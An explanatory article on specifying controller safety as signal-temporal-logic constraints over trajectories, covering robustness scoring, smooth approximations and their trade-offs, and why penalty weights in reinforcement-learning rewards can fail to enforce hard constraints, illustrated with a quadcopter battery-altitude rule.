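# Safety as hard logical constraints on trajectories, compared with reward functions in reinforcement learning

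## What are trajectories, safety requirements and rewards?

A controller is a program that steers a machine. It reads measurements such as position, speed or battery charge and chooses the next command for the motors. Engineers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error using a number, called a reward, that it receives at each step. Designers can state what they want through rewards or through a formula about the machine's behaviour over a whole run. The formula uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine conditions on measurable quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle, and every run either satisfies or violates it. Satisfying the formula does not depend on a running total, whereas rewards add up, so a gain at one moment can make up for a loss at another.

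Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) drew this contrast in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, where they tested robot controllers in simulation. They wrote safety requirements as formulas, then used Bayesian optimization, a statistical method for choosing informative experiments, to search for conditions under which the controllers violated those requirements.

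### The closed loop and its trajectories

At each time step, a system has a state, which is a list of numbers such as height, velocity and charge. The controller turns the state, or as much of it as the sensors report, into a command. The command and any disturbance, such as a gust of wind, together produce the next state, which the controller then reads. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. Control engineers usually call the controller a "feedback controller", while reinforcement learning researchers usually call it a "policy". *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on controllers that learn from data, treats the two terms as equivalent.

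Ghosh and colleagues represent everything uncertain about a run before it starts as a set of environment parameters, w, which can include the weather, the friction of a surface, sensor errors and the behaviour of other vehicles. In one of their examples, a car must stop before an obstacle, but its sensor may misreport the obstacle's position at each of 100 time steps, so w is a list of 100 readings. In another, a standard exercise in which a car has to climb out of a valley, w has five entries: the starting position and velocity, the goal's location, the top speed and the engine power.

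In these examples, the value of w determines the whole run. The trajectory, written ξ, is the finite sequence of states in that run. For the car in the valley, it is a list of positions and velocities. Putting all the randomness into w is a modelling choice, and it changes the tester's question from how likely a crash is to whether any permitted w leads to one. The new question involves no probabilities, but its answer depends on which values of w the tester permits. If the strongest permitted wind is 10 metres per second, the answer does not apply to stronger winds.

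### A rule for a quadcopter

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate their formulas with a quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, which may not fly above 3 m when its battery is below 30%. With h for altitude in metres and b for charge as a fraction, the rule reads:

b < 0.3 → h < 3

The arrow means "implies". An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a quadcopter with 80% charge may fly at any height. The rule requires that at every moment of the flight, either the battery has at least 30% charge or the aircraft is below 3 m. One second at 4 m with 25% charge breaks it, however well the rest of the flight goes.

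The rule mentions only the present height and charge, but a controller has to look ahead to obey it. Suppose the quadcopter is at 50 m with 31% charge. It complies now, but if the next percentage point drains faster than the aircraft can descend 47 m, a violation is already unavoidable. Schoellig and colleagues point out that, in general, some states satisfy every constraint now but leave no way to keep satisfying them. The controller therefore has to start descending early, which makes it natural to judge the whole trajectory.

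### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use "safety" in a narrower sense than engineers do. Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact by treating a property as the set of infinite executions that have it. A property is a safety property if every execution outside the set begins with a finite sequence of steps that no continuation can turn into an execution in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps can be continued into an execution in the set.

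The quadcopter rule is a safety property because a violation happens at an identifiable moment and nothing the aircraft does later can undo it. "The quadcopter eventually returns to its charging pad" is a liveness property because, at any point in an endless flight, it might still return. Many requirements combine the two. "Hover until the operator gives the signal" requires that the aircraft not stop hovering before the signal (safety) and that the signal eventually come (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of property are proved differently. One proves safety by showing that some condition holds at the start and that each step preserves it, and typically proves liveness by finding a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever.

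The distinction between safety and liveness is less clear for real machines, because their trajectories end. "Returns to the pad within ten minutes" is a safety property by the 1985 definition, even though it sounds like liveness, because the failure happens at a definite moment, when the ten minutes run out without a landing, and can't be undone. Robotics uses the term "safety" even more loosely. Ghosh and colleagues count a run of the valley car as safe if it reaches the goal quickly, which most people would call performance, or if it both stays near its starting point and keeps its velocity within bounds.

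A pure safety property is also easy to satisfy by doing nothing. For example, a quadcopter that never leaves the ground obeys the altitude rule. Designers therefore need to specify what the machine should do, and in reinforcement learning they use the reward for this.

### From programs to signals

The language for such requirements grew out of work on software. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) was concerned with programs such as operating systems, which run indefinitely and so never produce a final answer to check. He reduced the existing notions of correctness to two. Invariance means that a condition holds in every state of every possible execution. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later, as when a system grants each request it receives. His framework covered anything that evolves in discrete steps, and he mentioned robot-driving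 programs as an example. But his formulas did not specify exact timing, so a response could satisfy them whether it took 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds.

According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), Pnueli's original logic rested on the single notion "forever", and his successors added "next", "until" and "since". Others attached clock times to these words. The most important extension for controllers is signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004. Its basic statements compare real-valued signals with numbers.

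Maler and Ničković's own field was circuit design. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, gives the example of a signal that must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Whenever a trigger switches on, the signal must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The quadcopter rule in the same notation is "always (b < 0.3 → h < 3)". The verdict on a recorded signal is true or false. If the recording ends before an "eventually" condition is met, the verdict is false, even if the condition would have been met moments later.

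Ghosh and colleagues use a smaller grammar. Its building blocks are predicates, written μ, which are smooth real-valued functions of a trajectory. A predicate is satisfied when its value is above zero. "And", "or" and "not" join predicates into a specification, written φ. The grammar has no "always" or "eventually", but when a run has finitely many steps, "always" can be written as a long "and" with one clause per step, and "eventually" as a long "or". Timing can also go inside a predicate. For instance, the braking car's only predicate is its smallest distance to the obstacle over the whole run. A specification also gives each trajectory a numerical score, which is positive when the trajectory complies.

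### Rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning describes the same loop in different terms. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that gives a number at each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also includes a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ, a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

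The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the usual aim is the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the policy and the environment. Because the formula adds up rewards within a run and averages across runs, good steps can offset bad steps, and good runs can offset bad runs. For example, a policy that always earns 10 has the same expected return as one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability.

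### Three meanings of "hard"

Researchers who want safety as well as reward usually add a constraint to this maximization and call the constraint hard or soft. What they mean by "hard" varies a good deal.

In the strictest sense, a hard constraint must hold on every possible trajectory. Ghosh and colleagues require that φ be satisfied for all w in the permitted set. Schoellig and colleagues apply the same idea to controllers that must withstand any disturbance within known bounds. The bounds are essential because no quadcopter can hold its altitude against arbitrarily strong wind. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use a similar definition for probabilistic models, calling a constraint hard when the policy visits an unsafe state with probability zero. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) also uses "hard" only when the state stays within the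 safe set at every time step.

A chance constraint is weaker because it only requires a trajectory to comply from beginning to end with at least a stated probability, which *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) writes as 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, one flight in a hundred may break the altitude rule, and the constraint doesn't limit how badly that flight breaks it.

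The most common formulation in reinforcement learning limits an average cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost to each step, such as 1 for every second above 3 m on a low battery, and requires the expected total cost to stay within a limit d. Schoellig and colleagues rightly classify this as "relaxed" safety. Suppose d = 2 seconds per flight. One fleet meets the limit with 2 seconds of violation on every flight. Another meets it with no violations on 99 of every 100 flights and 200 seconds of violation on the remaining one. A chance constraint with δ = 0.01 rules out the first fleet and accepts the second, while the strictest reading rules out both.

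An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that a policy can meet a limit on average damage and still exceed that limit in many episodes. In a small decision process, each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and a move to the right brings neither. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, taking exactly 5 damage in every episode. If only average damage is limited to 5, the best policy that the experiment considers goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is also 5, but this works out to no damage in a sixth of episodes and more than 5 in about a third. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the general point that even the optimal solution of an average-cost problem can contain individual trajectories that break the underlying condition.

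Wachi and colleagues connect the two formulations by noting that the probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. An average of at most 0.01 unsafe seconds per flight therefore guarantees the one-in-a-hundred chance constraint. The converse is false, as the fleet with one terrible flight shows, and Mestres and colleagues note that the two formulations are not equivalent. They become equivalent when the limit is exactly zero, because costs are never negative and so an expected total of zero means that the probability of a violation is zero. Wagner and colleagues use this fact to restate their hard-constrained problem as an average-cost one. Most published work, however, sets the limit above zero. Wagner and colleagues give the example of a limit of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, and object that no positive limit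 can be right where a violation means catastrophe.

That objection applies only to some requirements. As the same paper acknowledges, a designer may sensibly limit battery use and mechanical wear on average. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) places methods on a continuum from hard to soft. It recommends hard methods for collisions or voltage limits, where even one violation is unacceptable, and soft methods for preferences and recoverable errors, such as a slight overshoot in speed. The hard methods in that review also have drawbacks, since they need accurate models and are quite cautious.

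In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues made the strong claim that their specifications, "unlike reward functions in reinforcement learning, are expressive and impose hard constraints" on the system. "Hard" here has the strictest of the meanings above, that the system must comply for every permitted w. "Impose" is less exact, because the controllers in their benchmark experiments were trained with ordinary rewards, and the formulas were used only afterwards to test the finished controllers. Ghosh and colleagues also liken a specification's numerical score to a reward function, with lower values for worse violations, so specifications and reward functions differ less than the abstract suggests.

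## How does a logical formula become a number?

A few rules produce the score that Ghosh and colleagues liken to a reward. Each rule computes a formula's score from the scores of its parts, so a computer can start with the predicates and work up to one number for the run.

### Grammar and scoring rules

In the grammar that Ghosh and colleagues use, "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) can join specifications of any size, but "not" (¬) can appear only directly before a predicate. A designer therefore has to move other negations inward, since "not (A or B)" means the same as "not A and not B". The implication "φ → ψ" is shorthand for "¬φ ∨ ψ". For example, (μ₁ ∨ μ₂) → (μ₃ ∨ μ₄) becomes (¬μ₁ ∧ ¬μ₂) ∨ (μ₃ ∨ μ₄).

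Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give a simple way to see where the scoring rules come from. Write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. Then "not" changes the sign. "And" takes the minimum, because the result is +1 only if both parts are +1, and "or" takes the maximum. The numerical score keeps these operations but starts from the actual values of the predicates:

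- score of μ = μ(ξ)
- score of ¬μ = −μ(ξ)
- score of φ ∧ ψ = min(score of φ, score of ψ)
- score of φ ∨ ψ = max(score of φ, score of ψ)

The quadcopter rule, b < 0.3 → h < 3, becomes "the charge is not below 0.3, or the height is below 3". Its two predicates are b − 0.3 and 3 − h, so its score at any moment is

max(b − 0.3, 3 − h).

### Adding time

Signal temporal logic attaches a time window to each temporal operator. "Always φ" scores the minimum of φ's scores over the window, and "eventually φ" scores the maximum. Here is the quadcopter rule on a flight of three steps:

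| Step | Charge b | Height h | b − 0.3 | 3 − h | Score of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.5 m | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 2.8 m | −0.01 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.2 m | −0.05 | −0.2 | −0.05 |

At step 1 the aircraft is above the altitude allowed on a low battery, but its battery is not low. At step 2 the battery is low, but the aircraft has descended below that altitude. At step 3 the battery is low and the aircraft is too high, so both predicates are negative. "Always" takes the minimum over the three steps, min(0.20, 0.20, −0.05) = −0.05, and the negative score means the flight violates the formula.

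"φ until ψ" requires ψ to hold at some moment in the window and φ to hold at every moment before it. Each moment in the window is a candidate for ψ. A candidate's score is the minimum of ψ's score at that moment and φ's scores at all earlier moments, and the formula's score is the highest candidate score. Suppose a quadcopter must stay more than 1 m above the ground until it is within 1 m of its pad, measured horizontally. Over four steps, φ's score (height minus 1 m) is 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and −1.0, and ψ's score (1 m minus horizontal distance to the pad) is −6, −2, 0.4 and 0.8. The four candidates score −6, −2, 0.4 and 0.3, so the formula scores 0.4. The descent below 1 m at step 4 does not lower the score, because the quadcopter had already reached the pad at step 3. Definitions differ on whether φ must also hold at the moment ψ becomes true. If it must, this flight scores 0.3.

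Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, follow the usual practice of defining the other two operators in terms of "until". They write "eventually φ" as "true until φ" and "always φ" as "not eventually not φ".

Because the 2018 grammar lacks these operators, Ghosh and colleagues defined their predicates over whole trajectories. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm passes if it reaches its target or if it does not rotate unnecessarily, and the rotation predicate depends on the total rotation over the run. STL's scoring rules cannot produce that total because they compare values from different moments but never add them. Whole-trajectory predicates can, so a hard constraint can contain a sum much like the one in a return, although the constraint compares the sum with a fixed threshold.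 The disadvantage is that the formula μ₁ ∨ μ₂ no longer shows what has to happen when.

### Why the sign gives the verdict

A scoring method is sound if the sign of the score always matches the formula's truth value. For the minimum and maximum rules, this can be checked by starting with the simplest parts of the formula and working up. A predicate is true when its value is positive, by definition. "Not" changes the sign of the score, so a positive score becomes negative, as it should. The minimum of two scores is positive exactly when both are, and the maximum is positive exactly when at least one is. "Always", "eventually" and "until" are built from minima and maxima, so their scores also have the correct sign.

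A sum of scores can be positive even when one step breaks the rule. The three steps of the quadcopter's flight scored 0.20, 0.20 and −0.05, which add up to 0.35. The minimum is −0.05, and it stays negative however high steps 1 and 2 score.

The argument does not cover a score of exactly zero, which can occur whether the rule is obeyed or broken. An aircraft at 3.5 m with exactly 30% charge obeys the rule, since its charge is not below 30%, and it scores max(0, −0.5) = 0. An aircraft at exactly 3 m with 25% charge breaks the rule, since its altitude is not below 3 m, and it scores max(−0.05, 0) = 0. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, therefore proved soundness only for scores above and below zero. Their predicates measure the distance to the edge of a permitted region, and that distance is zero at the edge whether or not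 the edge is permitted.

Whether a value of zero satisfies the formula is a matter of convention. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied, so a formula and its negation can oddly both count as satisfied, because −0 = 0. Ghosh and colleagues count zero as a violation. Both can then fail, but this is the better error for a safety test because at worst it causes a false alarm.

### What the size of the score means

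Fainekos and Pappas start from the requirement that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. They draw two signals that meet this requirement, one so narrowly that a little added noise makes it fail. A true-or-false test gives both signals the same result.

Fainekos and Pappas define the robustness degree of a compliant signal as its distance from the nearest violating signal, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. The degree is the radius of the widest tube around the signal that contains only compliant signals. For a violating signal, the degree is minus the distance to the nearest compliant one.

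Finding the nearest violating signal is usually impractical, but the minimum and maximum rules give a cautious estimate of its distance. Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a signal scores ε, every signal within |ε| of it gets the same true-or-false result. This works because minima and maxima never magnify a change. If every predicate's value changes by less than 0.2, the formula's score also changes by less than 0.2, so a score of 0.2 cannot fall to zero. In one of their examples, the signal sin t + sin 2t must, among other things, stay between −2 and 2. It peaks at about 1.76 and scores about 0.24, and any signal within 0.24 of it also complies.

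With this guarantee, one simulation can verify many possible runs. If changing the starting position within some range moves the trajectory by at most 0.1 m, and the simulated run scores 0.3 m, then every run that starts in that range satisfies the formula. The same reasoning applies between measurements. Suppose an aircraft must always stay below 3 m, climbs at no more than 2 metres per second, and records its height ten times a second. It can climb at most 0.2 m between readings, so a score above 0.2 m rules out a violation between them.

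The score can understate the true margin. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two intervals cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal has a margin of 2. But each interval on its own gives a margin of 1, and the score is the larger of these two margins, so it is also 1. In another of their examples, every possible signal satisfies the formula, yet the score is zero. These gaps come from "or", "eventually" and "until". For a signal that satisfies a formula built only from "and" and "always", with any "not" directly in front of a predicate, the score equals the true margin. Many basic safety rules, such as staying away from several obstacles throughout a flight, have this form.

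The tolerance is a physical distance only if the predicates' values are distances. Donzé and Maler state the guarantee in terms of changes to those values, which can be any function of the state. For example, a designer could write the 3 m limit as 9 − h² > 0. An aircraft at 2 m then scores 5. The positive sign correctly shows that the aircraft is within the limit, but its distance from the limit is 1 m, not 5 m.

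### Comparing a battery with a height

At step 3, the quadcopter has 5 percentage points too little charge and is 0.2 m too high. The score is −0.05, the battery's figure, because 0.05 is smaller than 0.2, even though one is a fraction of a battery's charge and the other is a length in metres. The altitude excess does not affect the score.

When no condition in an "or" is met, the maximum selects the one that is numerically closest to being met. Here it selects the charge condition, missed by 0.05 (5%), over the altitude condition, missed by 0.2 m. That is the wrong one to repair, because a quadcopter can't gain charge in flight but can easily descend 0.2 m.

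The choice of units also affects comparisons between failures. Ghosh and colleagues read a lower score as a more dangerous failure. Compare step 3 with a second failure, in which the aircraft has 28% charge and flies at 10 m:

| Scaling of the predicates | 25% charge at 3.2 m | 28% charge at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Charge as a fraction, height in metres | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Charge in percent, height in metres | −0.2 | −2 |
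| Charge as a fraction, height divided by 10 m | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Charge as a fraction, height divided by 120 m | −0.002 | −0.02 |

In the original units, flying 7 m too high looks like the milder failure, but expressing the charge in percent reverses the order. All eight scores are still negative, because multiplying a predicate by a positive number never changes its sign. A bad choice of units therefore cannot make an unsafe run score as safe, but it can mislead anyone who uses the score to rank failures, decide what to fix, or guide a search.

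Experimenters sometimes choose the scale deliberately. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, describes a grasping experiment in which the gripper should not be too high when it closes. The experimenters wrote one condition as "gripper_diff × 1000 > 9", although "gripper_diff > 0.009" is true in the same cases. With the larger numbers, runs in which the gripper never closed score 9, which separates them from the other runs on a plot.

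The usual remedy is to normalize, dividing each predicate by a typical range so that all of them lie between −1 and 1. Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, assumes this throughout the part of the thesis on STL. Normalization removes the units, but someone still has to choose the ranges. The last two rows of the table divide the height by 10 m and by 120 m, both plausible ceilings for a small aircraft, and the two failures are equally bad in one row but not in the other. The choice of ranges is therefore a judgement about how much battery matters compared with height, like the choice of weights in a reward function. But while the weights can change which behaviour counts as best, the ranges don't affect whether a trajectory satisfies the formula.

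### Scores that look beyond the worst moment

Even when every predicate has the same units, the minimum discards a lot of information. Ahmad compares two robots that must stay at least 1 m from an obstacle. A robot that stays at 1.01 m for the whole run gets the same score, 0.01, as one that keeps 5 m away except for a single step at 1.01 m.

The thesis uses a score that Mehdipour and colleagues proposed in 2019, based on arithmetic and geometric means. If all the parts r₁, …, r_N of an "and" are positive, the score is

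((1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_N))^(1/N) − 1.

Otherwise, the score is the average of the parts after replacing every positive part with zero. The robot that usually keeps 5 m away now scores higher. The sign is still sound, because good steps add nothing to the score once any step fails. The quadcopter's flight scores (0 + 0 − 0.05)/3, or about −0.017.

This score no longer measures tolerance to disturbance. Two conditions with scores of 0.001 and 1 give √(1.001 × 2) − 1, or about 0.41. If a tiny disturbance moves the first score from 0.001 to −0.001, the result drops to −0.0005. So a run that scores 0.41 could be close to failing. The average also dilutes short violations, so the same bad step in a flight of 1,000 steps would score −0.00005.

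Donzé and Maler point out that the ordinary score also does not reflect timing. Suppose a signal must become positive at some point within a window. One signal is positive for most of the window, one spikes briefly, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. If all three reach the same peak, they score the same, even though a slight delay would make the last one fail. Donzé and Maler define a separate score, time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later without changing whether the formula holds. If a quadcopter must land within ten minutes, and it lands two seconds before the limit and stays down, its time robustness against delay is two seconds. Time robustness complements the ordinary score and, unlike the averaging score, has a clear physical meaning.

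### Why minimum and maximum are not smooth

A function is smooth here if its slope changes gradually. Suppose the quadcopter is at 2.8 m and its charge is 40%. The rule scores max(0.1, 0.2) = 0.2. Raising the charge does not change the score until the charge reaches 50%, after which the score rises with it. The slope jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, so the graph has a kink. Every minimum and maximum can introduce such kinks, even if the predicates are smooth. Moving a minimum over time into a predicate, as in the braking-car example, does not remove the kinks.

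Kinks cause trouble for optimization methods that follow slopes and for statistical models that assume smoothness. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) describes a related difficulty called the shadowing problem. If three conditions all score −1 and a controller improves one of them, the overall score, which is the minimum of the three, is still −1, so a learning algorithm can't tell from the score that the change helped.

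A common replacement for the minimum is the log-sum-exp function. For m terms ρ₁, …, ρₘ and a positive number β, it is

softmin = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βρ₁) + … + e^(−βρₘ)).

The smallest term produces the largest exponential, so it dominates the sum, especially when β is large. The error is easy to bound. The sum is at least as large as its largest exponential and at most m times as large. Taking logarithms and dividing by −β gives

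min − ln(m)/β ≤ softmin ≤ min.

The corresponding function for the maximum is softmax = (1/β) ln(e^(βρ₁) + … + e^(βρₘ)), and the same argument gives

max ≤ softmax ≤ max + ln(m)/β.

The soft minimum never exceeds the true minimum, so if it is positive, every condition holds. Its only mistakes are false alarms, where it rejects a flight that complies. With β = 5, for example, a flight whose steps score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 gets about −0.06. The soft maximum is more dangerous because it can exceed the true maximum, so the smoothed rule can pass a step that breaks the original one. At step 3 of the quadcopter's flight, the true score is max(−0.05, −0.2) = −0.05, but the soft maximum with β = 5 is about +0.03.

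The smoothed score of a formula with both "and" and "or" can be too low or too high. For the quadcopter rule over three steps, it can be up to ln(3)/β too low or ln(2)/β too high. Subtracting ln(m)/β from every soft maximum ensures that the score is never too high, but causes more false alarms. Raising β shrinks the errors, but long runs need very large values. For an "always" over 1,000 steps, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes a β of about 700. At that value the function is still technically smooth, but its slope changes very abruptly near the kinks in the original function. The choice of β also depends on the units, since an error of 0.01 is trivial for a height in metres but more serious for a battery fraction.

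These compromises are unavoidable. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no score for "and" can be sound, smooth and idempotent, where idempotent means that "φ and φ" scores the same as φ. In their proof, A(x, y) is the combined score of two conditions that score x and y. If y is positive, soundness requires A to change sign as x passes through zero, so a continuous A must be zero whenever x = 0 and y > 0. Because A is constant along that line, its slope in the y direction is zero at the origin. The same argument with x and y swapped shows that the slope in the x direction is zero too. A smooth function with zero slope in both directions is nearly flat close to the origin, so A(ε, ε) must be much smaller than ε when ε is small, but idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε.

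Each method therefore lacks at least one desirable property. The ordinary minimum is not smooth. Log-sum-exp is not idempotent, since two equal scores of 0.2 combine to about 0.06 when β = 5. It is also only half sound, because a positive score means compliance but a negative score does not always mean violation. It reduces shadowing, because its slope with respect to each of m equal terms is 1/m. *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (Singh and Saha, 2025) classifies it as still subject to shadowing, but that does not fit the paper's own definition.

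Singh and Saha propose a score of their own that is smooth and idempotent and gives up soundness. It adds up the terms, subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between the largest and the smallest, and divides by the number of terms. The following table applies four scores for "always" to the quadcopter's step scores of 0.20, 0.20 and −0.05:

| Score | Result | Does a positive score guarantee compliance? | Smooth? |
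|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −0.05 | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic and geometric means | −0.017 | Yes | No |
| Log-sum-exp with β = 5 | −0.14 | Yes, for "and" and "always" | Yes |
| Singh and Saha, with their penalty setting of 0.3 | +0.11 | No | Yes |

The last score is positive even though the flight broke the rule, because two good steps outweighed a bad one. Singh and Saha argue that the score doesn't need to be sound when it is used only as a training reward, and they still judge the finished controllers with the ordinary minimum. For testing, Ghosh and colleagues fit a separate smooth model to each predicate and combine the models with the exact minimum and maximum instead of smoothed versions.

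## What changes when a requirement becomes a penalty in a reward?

The quadcopter's three step scores average about 0.12, which suggests that it obeyed the altitude rule with some margin, even though it broke the rule at the third step. A return can obscure a violation in the same way. Designers usually deal with this by choosing a penalty weight before training and subtracting the weighted penalty from the reward each time the machine breaks a rule.

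### A penalty sets a price

Suppose a delivery robot can take a risky route that earns 10 or a safe route that earns 8, and the designer subtracts C for each breach of a safety rule. If the risky route leads to a breach with probability p, its expected return is 10 − pC. It beats the safe route whenever

10 − pC > 8, which means p < 2/C.

With C = 100, a robot that maximizes expected return takes the risky route if it causes a breach on fewer than 2% of trips. With C = 1,000, the limit is 0.2%. A hard constraint in the strictest sense rules out the route if the probability of a breach is above zero.

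The tolerated breach rate also changes when the designer changes something unrelated to safety. If a bonus for fast delivery raises the risky route's advantage from 2 to 4, the tolerated rate doubles. Discounting can raise it too. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 for a breach 100 steps into the trip counts for only about 37, so if the two routes are still worth 10 and 8, the tolerated rate rises from 2% to about 5.5%.

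Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this kind of calculation for published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway there, and a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers they studied most closely gave enough information for the comparison, and in seven of those, crashing halfway had a higher return than staying parked.

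Knox and colleagues also calculated how rarely a car would have to crash for driving to score higher than staying parked. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would still score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply, and the calculation leaves out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. Even so, the designers probably did not mean to accept such risks. They chose weights that made training work, and those weights also determined how much driving could offset a crash.

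### When no fixed weight gives the right answer

For some problems, no penalty weight produces the behaviour the designer wants. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper they have since revised, argue that deep learning should use constraints instead of fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In their one-variable example, the goal is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the answer is the largest x the limit allows, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x is about 0.52 and cos x is about 0.87.

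Now replace the limit with a penalty of weight c, and minimize

cos x + c sin x.

The second derivative is −cos x − c sin x, which is negative between the endpoints. The graph is therefore shaped like a hill, and its lowest point must be at one end. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2:

- If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1, which breaks the limit.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which obeys the limit but makes cos x as large as possible.
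- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

The right answer lies between the ends, so no value of c finds it.

The example works because the penalty applies to all of sin x, including the part that the limit allows. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations, from their criticism, and such a penalty does solve this problem. Minimizing cos x + c · max(0, sin x − ε) gives arcsin ε whenever c is above √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)), or about 1.73 for ε = 0.5. A finite weight is enough because the maximum has a kink at the limit. As *CSPO* (2026) explains, smooth penalties such as the square of the excess typically match the constrained problem exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. The square is nearly flat close to the limit, so a tiny violation adds less to the penalty than it takes off cos x.

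The cosine example is therefore an argument against penalizing a quantity, such as total energy use, when the requirement is a limit on it. It does not apply to the delivery robot's penalty, which is zero for any trip without a breach.

That penalty works less well when the requirement limits how often breaches happen. Suppose the designer accepts breaches on 1% of trips, and the risky route leads to one on 5% of trips. The best plan within that limit is to take the risky route on a random fifth of trips, which earns 8.4 on average before any penalty. But the risky route has the higher return whenever C is below 40, and the safe route does whenever C is above 40. At exactly 40, both routes are worth 8, so every mixture of the two has the same return and the reward doesn't favor taking the risky route on one trip in five.

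In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) give a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are a poor fit for tasks that allow some risk. The difficulty disappears when the limit is zero, because the best plan is then always to take the safe route, and any C above 40 produces it.

### How large a penalty is large enough?

Defenders of penalties can therefore reply that a fixed penalty is able to reproduce even the strictest kind of constraint, provided it is large enough. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for a known, finite system. They studied runtime assurance, in which a program decides at each step whether an experimental controller or a trusted backup is in charge. If the system has n states, no randomness, and rewards between 0 and r_max, the following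 penalty for entering an unsafe state is enough:

r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

The proof compares the penalty with the other rewards a run could earn, which total at most r_max/(1 − γ). Some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. If such a policy ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so within the first n steps, because after that it can only repeat states it has already visited. Within those steps, discounting has not shrunk the penalty enough for the other rewards to offset it, so the return is negative. A safe policy's return is never negative, so if a safe policy exists, the best policy under the penalized reward is safe and earns as much as any safe policy can.

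The required penalty grows quickly with the number of states. For r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Number of states | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 270 |
| 1,000 | about 2.3 million |
| 10,000 | about 4 × 10⁴⁵ |

A grid of 100 by 100 positions already has 10,000 states, and the last penalty is too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, whose maximum is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the system is random, Miller and colleagues make the penalty even larger by dividing it by the probability of the least likely path of n steps, because a rare breach adds little to an average.

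These penalties are sufficient but often far larger than necessary. Massiani and colleagues derived a bound for systems without randomness that depends on how long failure can take once it is unavoidable. With the same rewards and discount factor, and runs that end at failure, a penalty of about 13 is enough if failure always follows within 10 steps. If it can take 500 steps, the bound rises to about 15,000. They also proved that raising the penalty above the bound does not make the optimal policy worse.

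To use this bound, the designer must know the delay. For the quadcopter at 50 m with 31% charge, the delay depends on how fast the battery drains, which varies with its age and the temperature. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) also derives how large a penalty must be, and notes that computing the underlying values requires a model of the system's dynamics.

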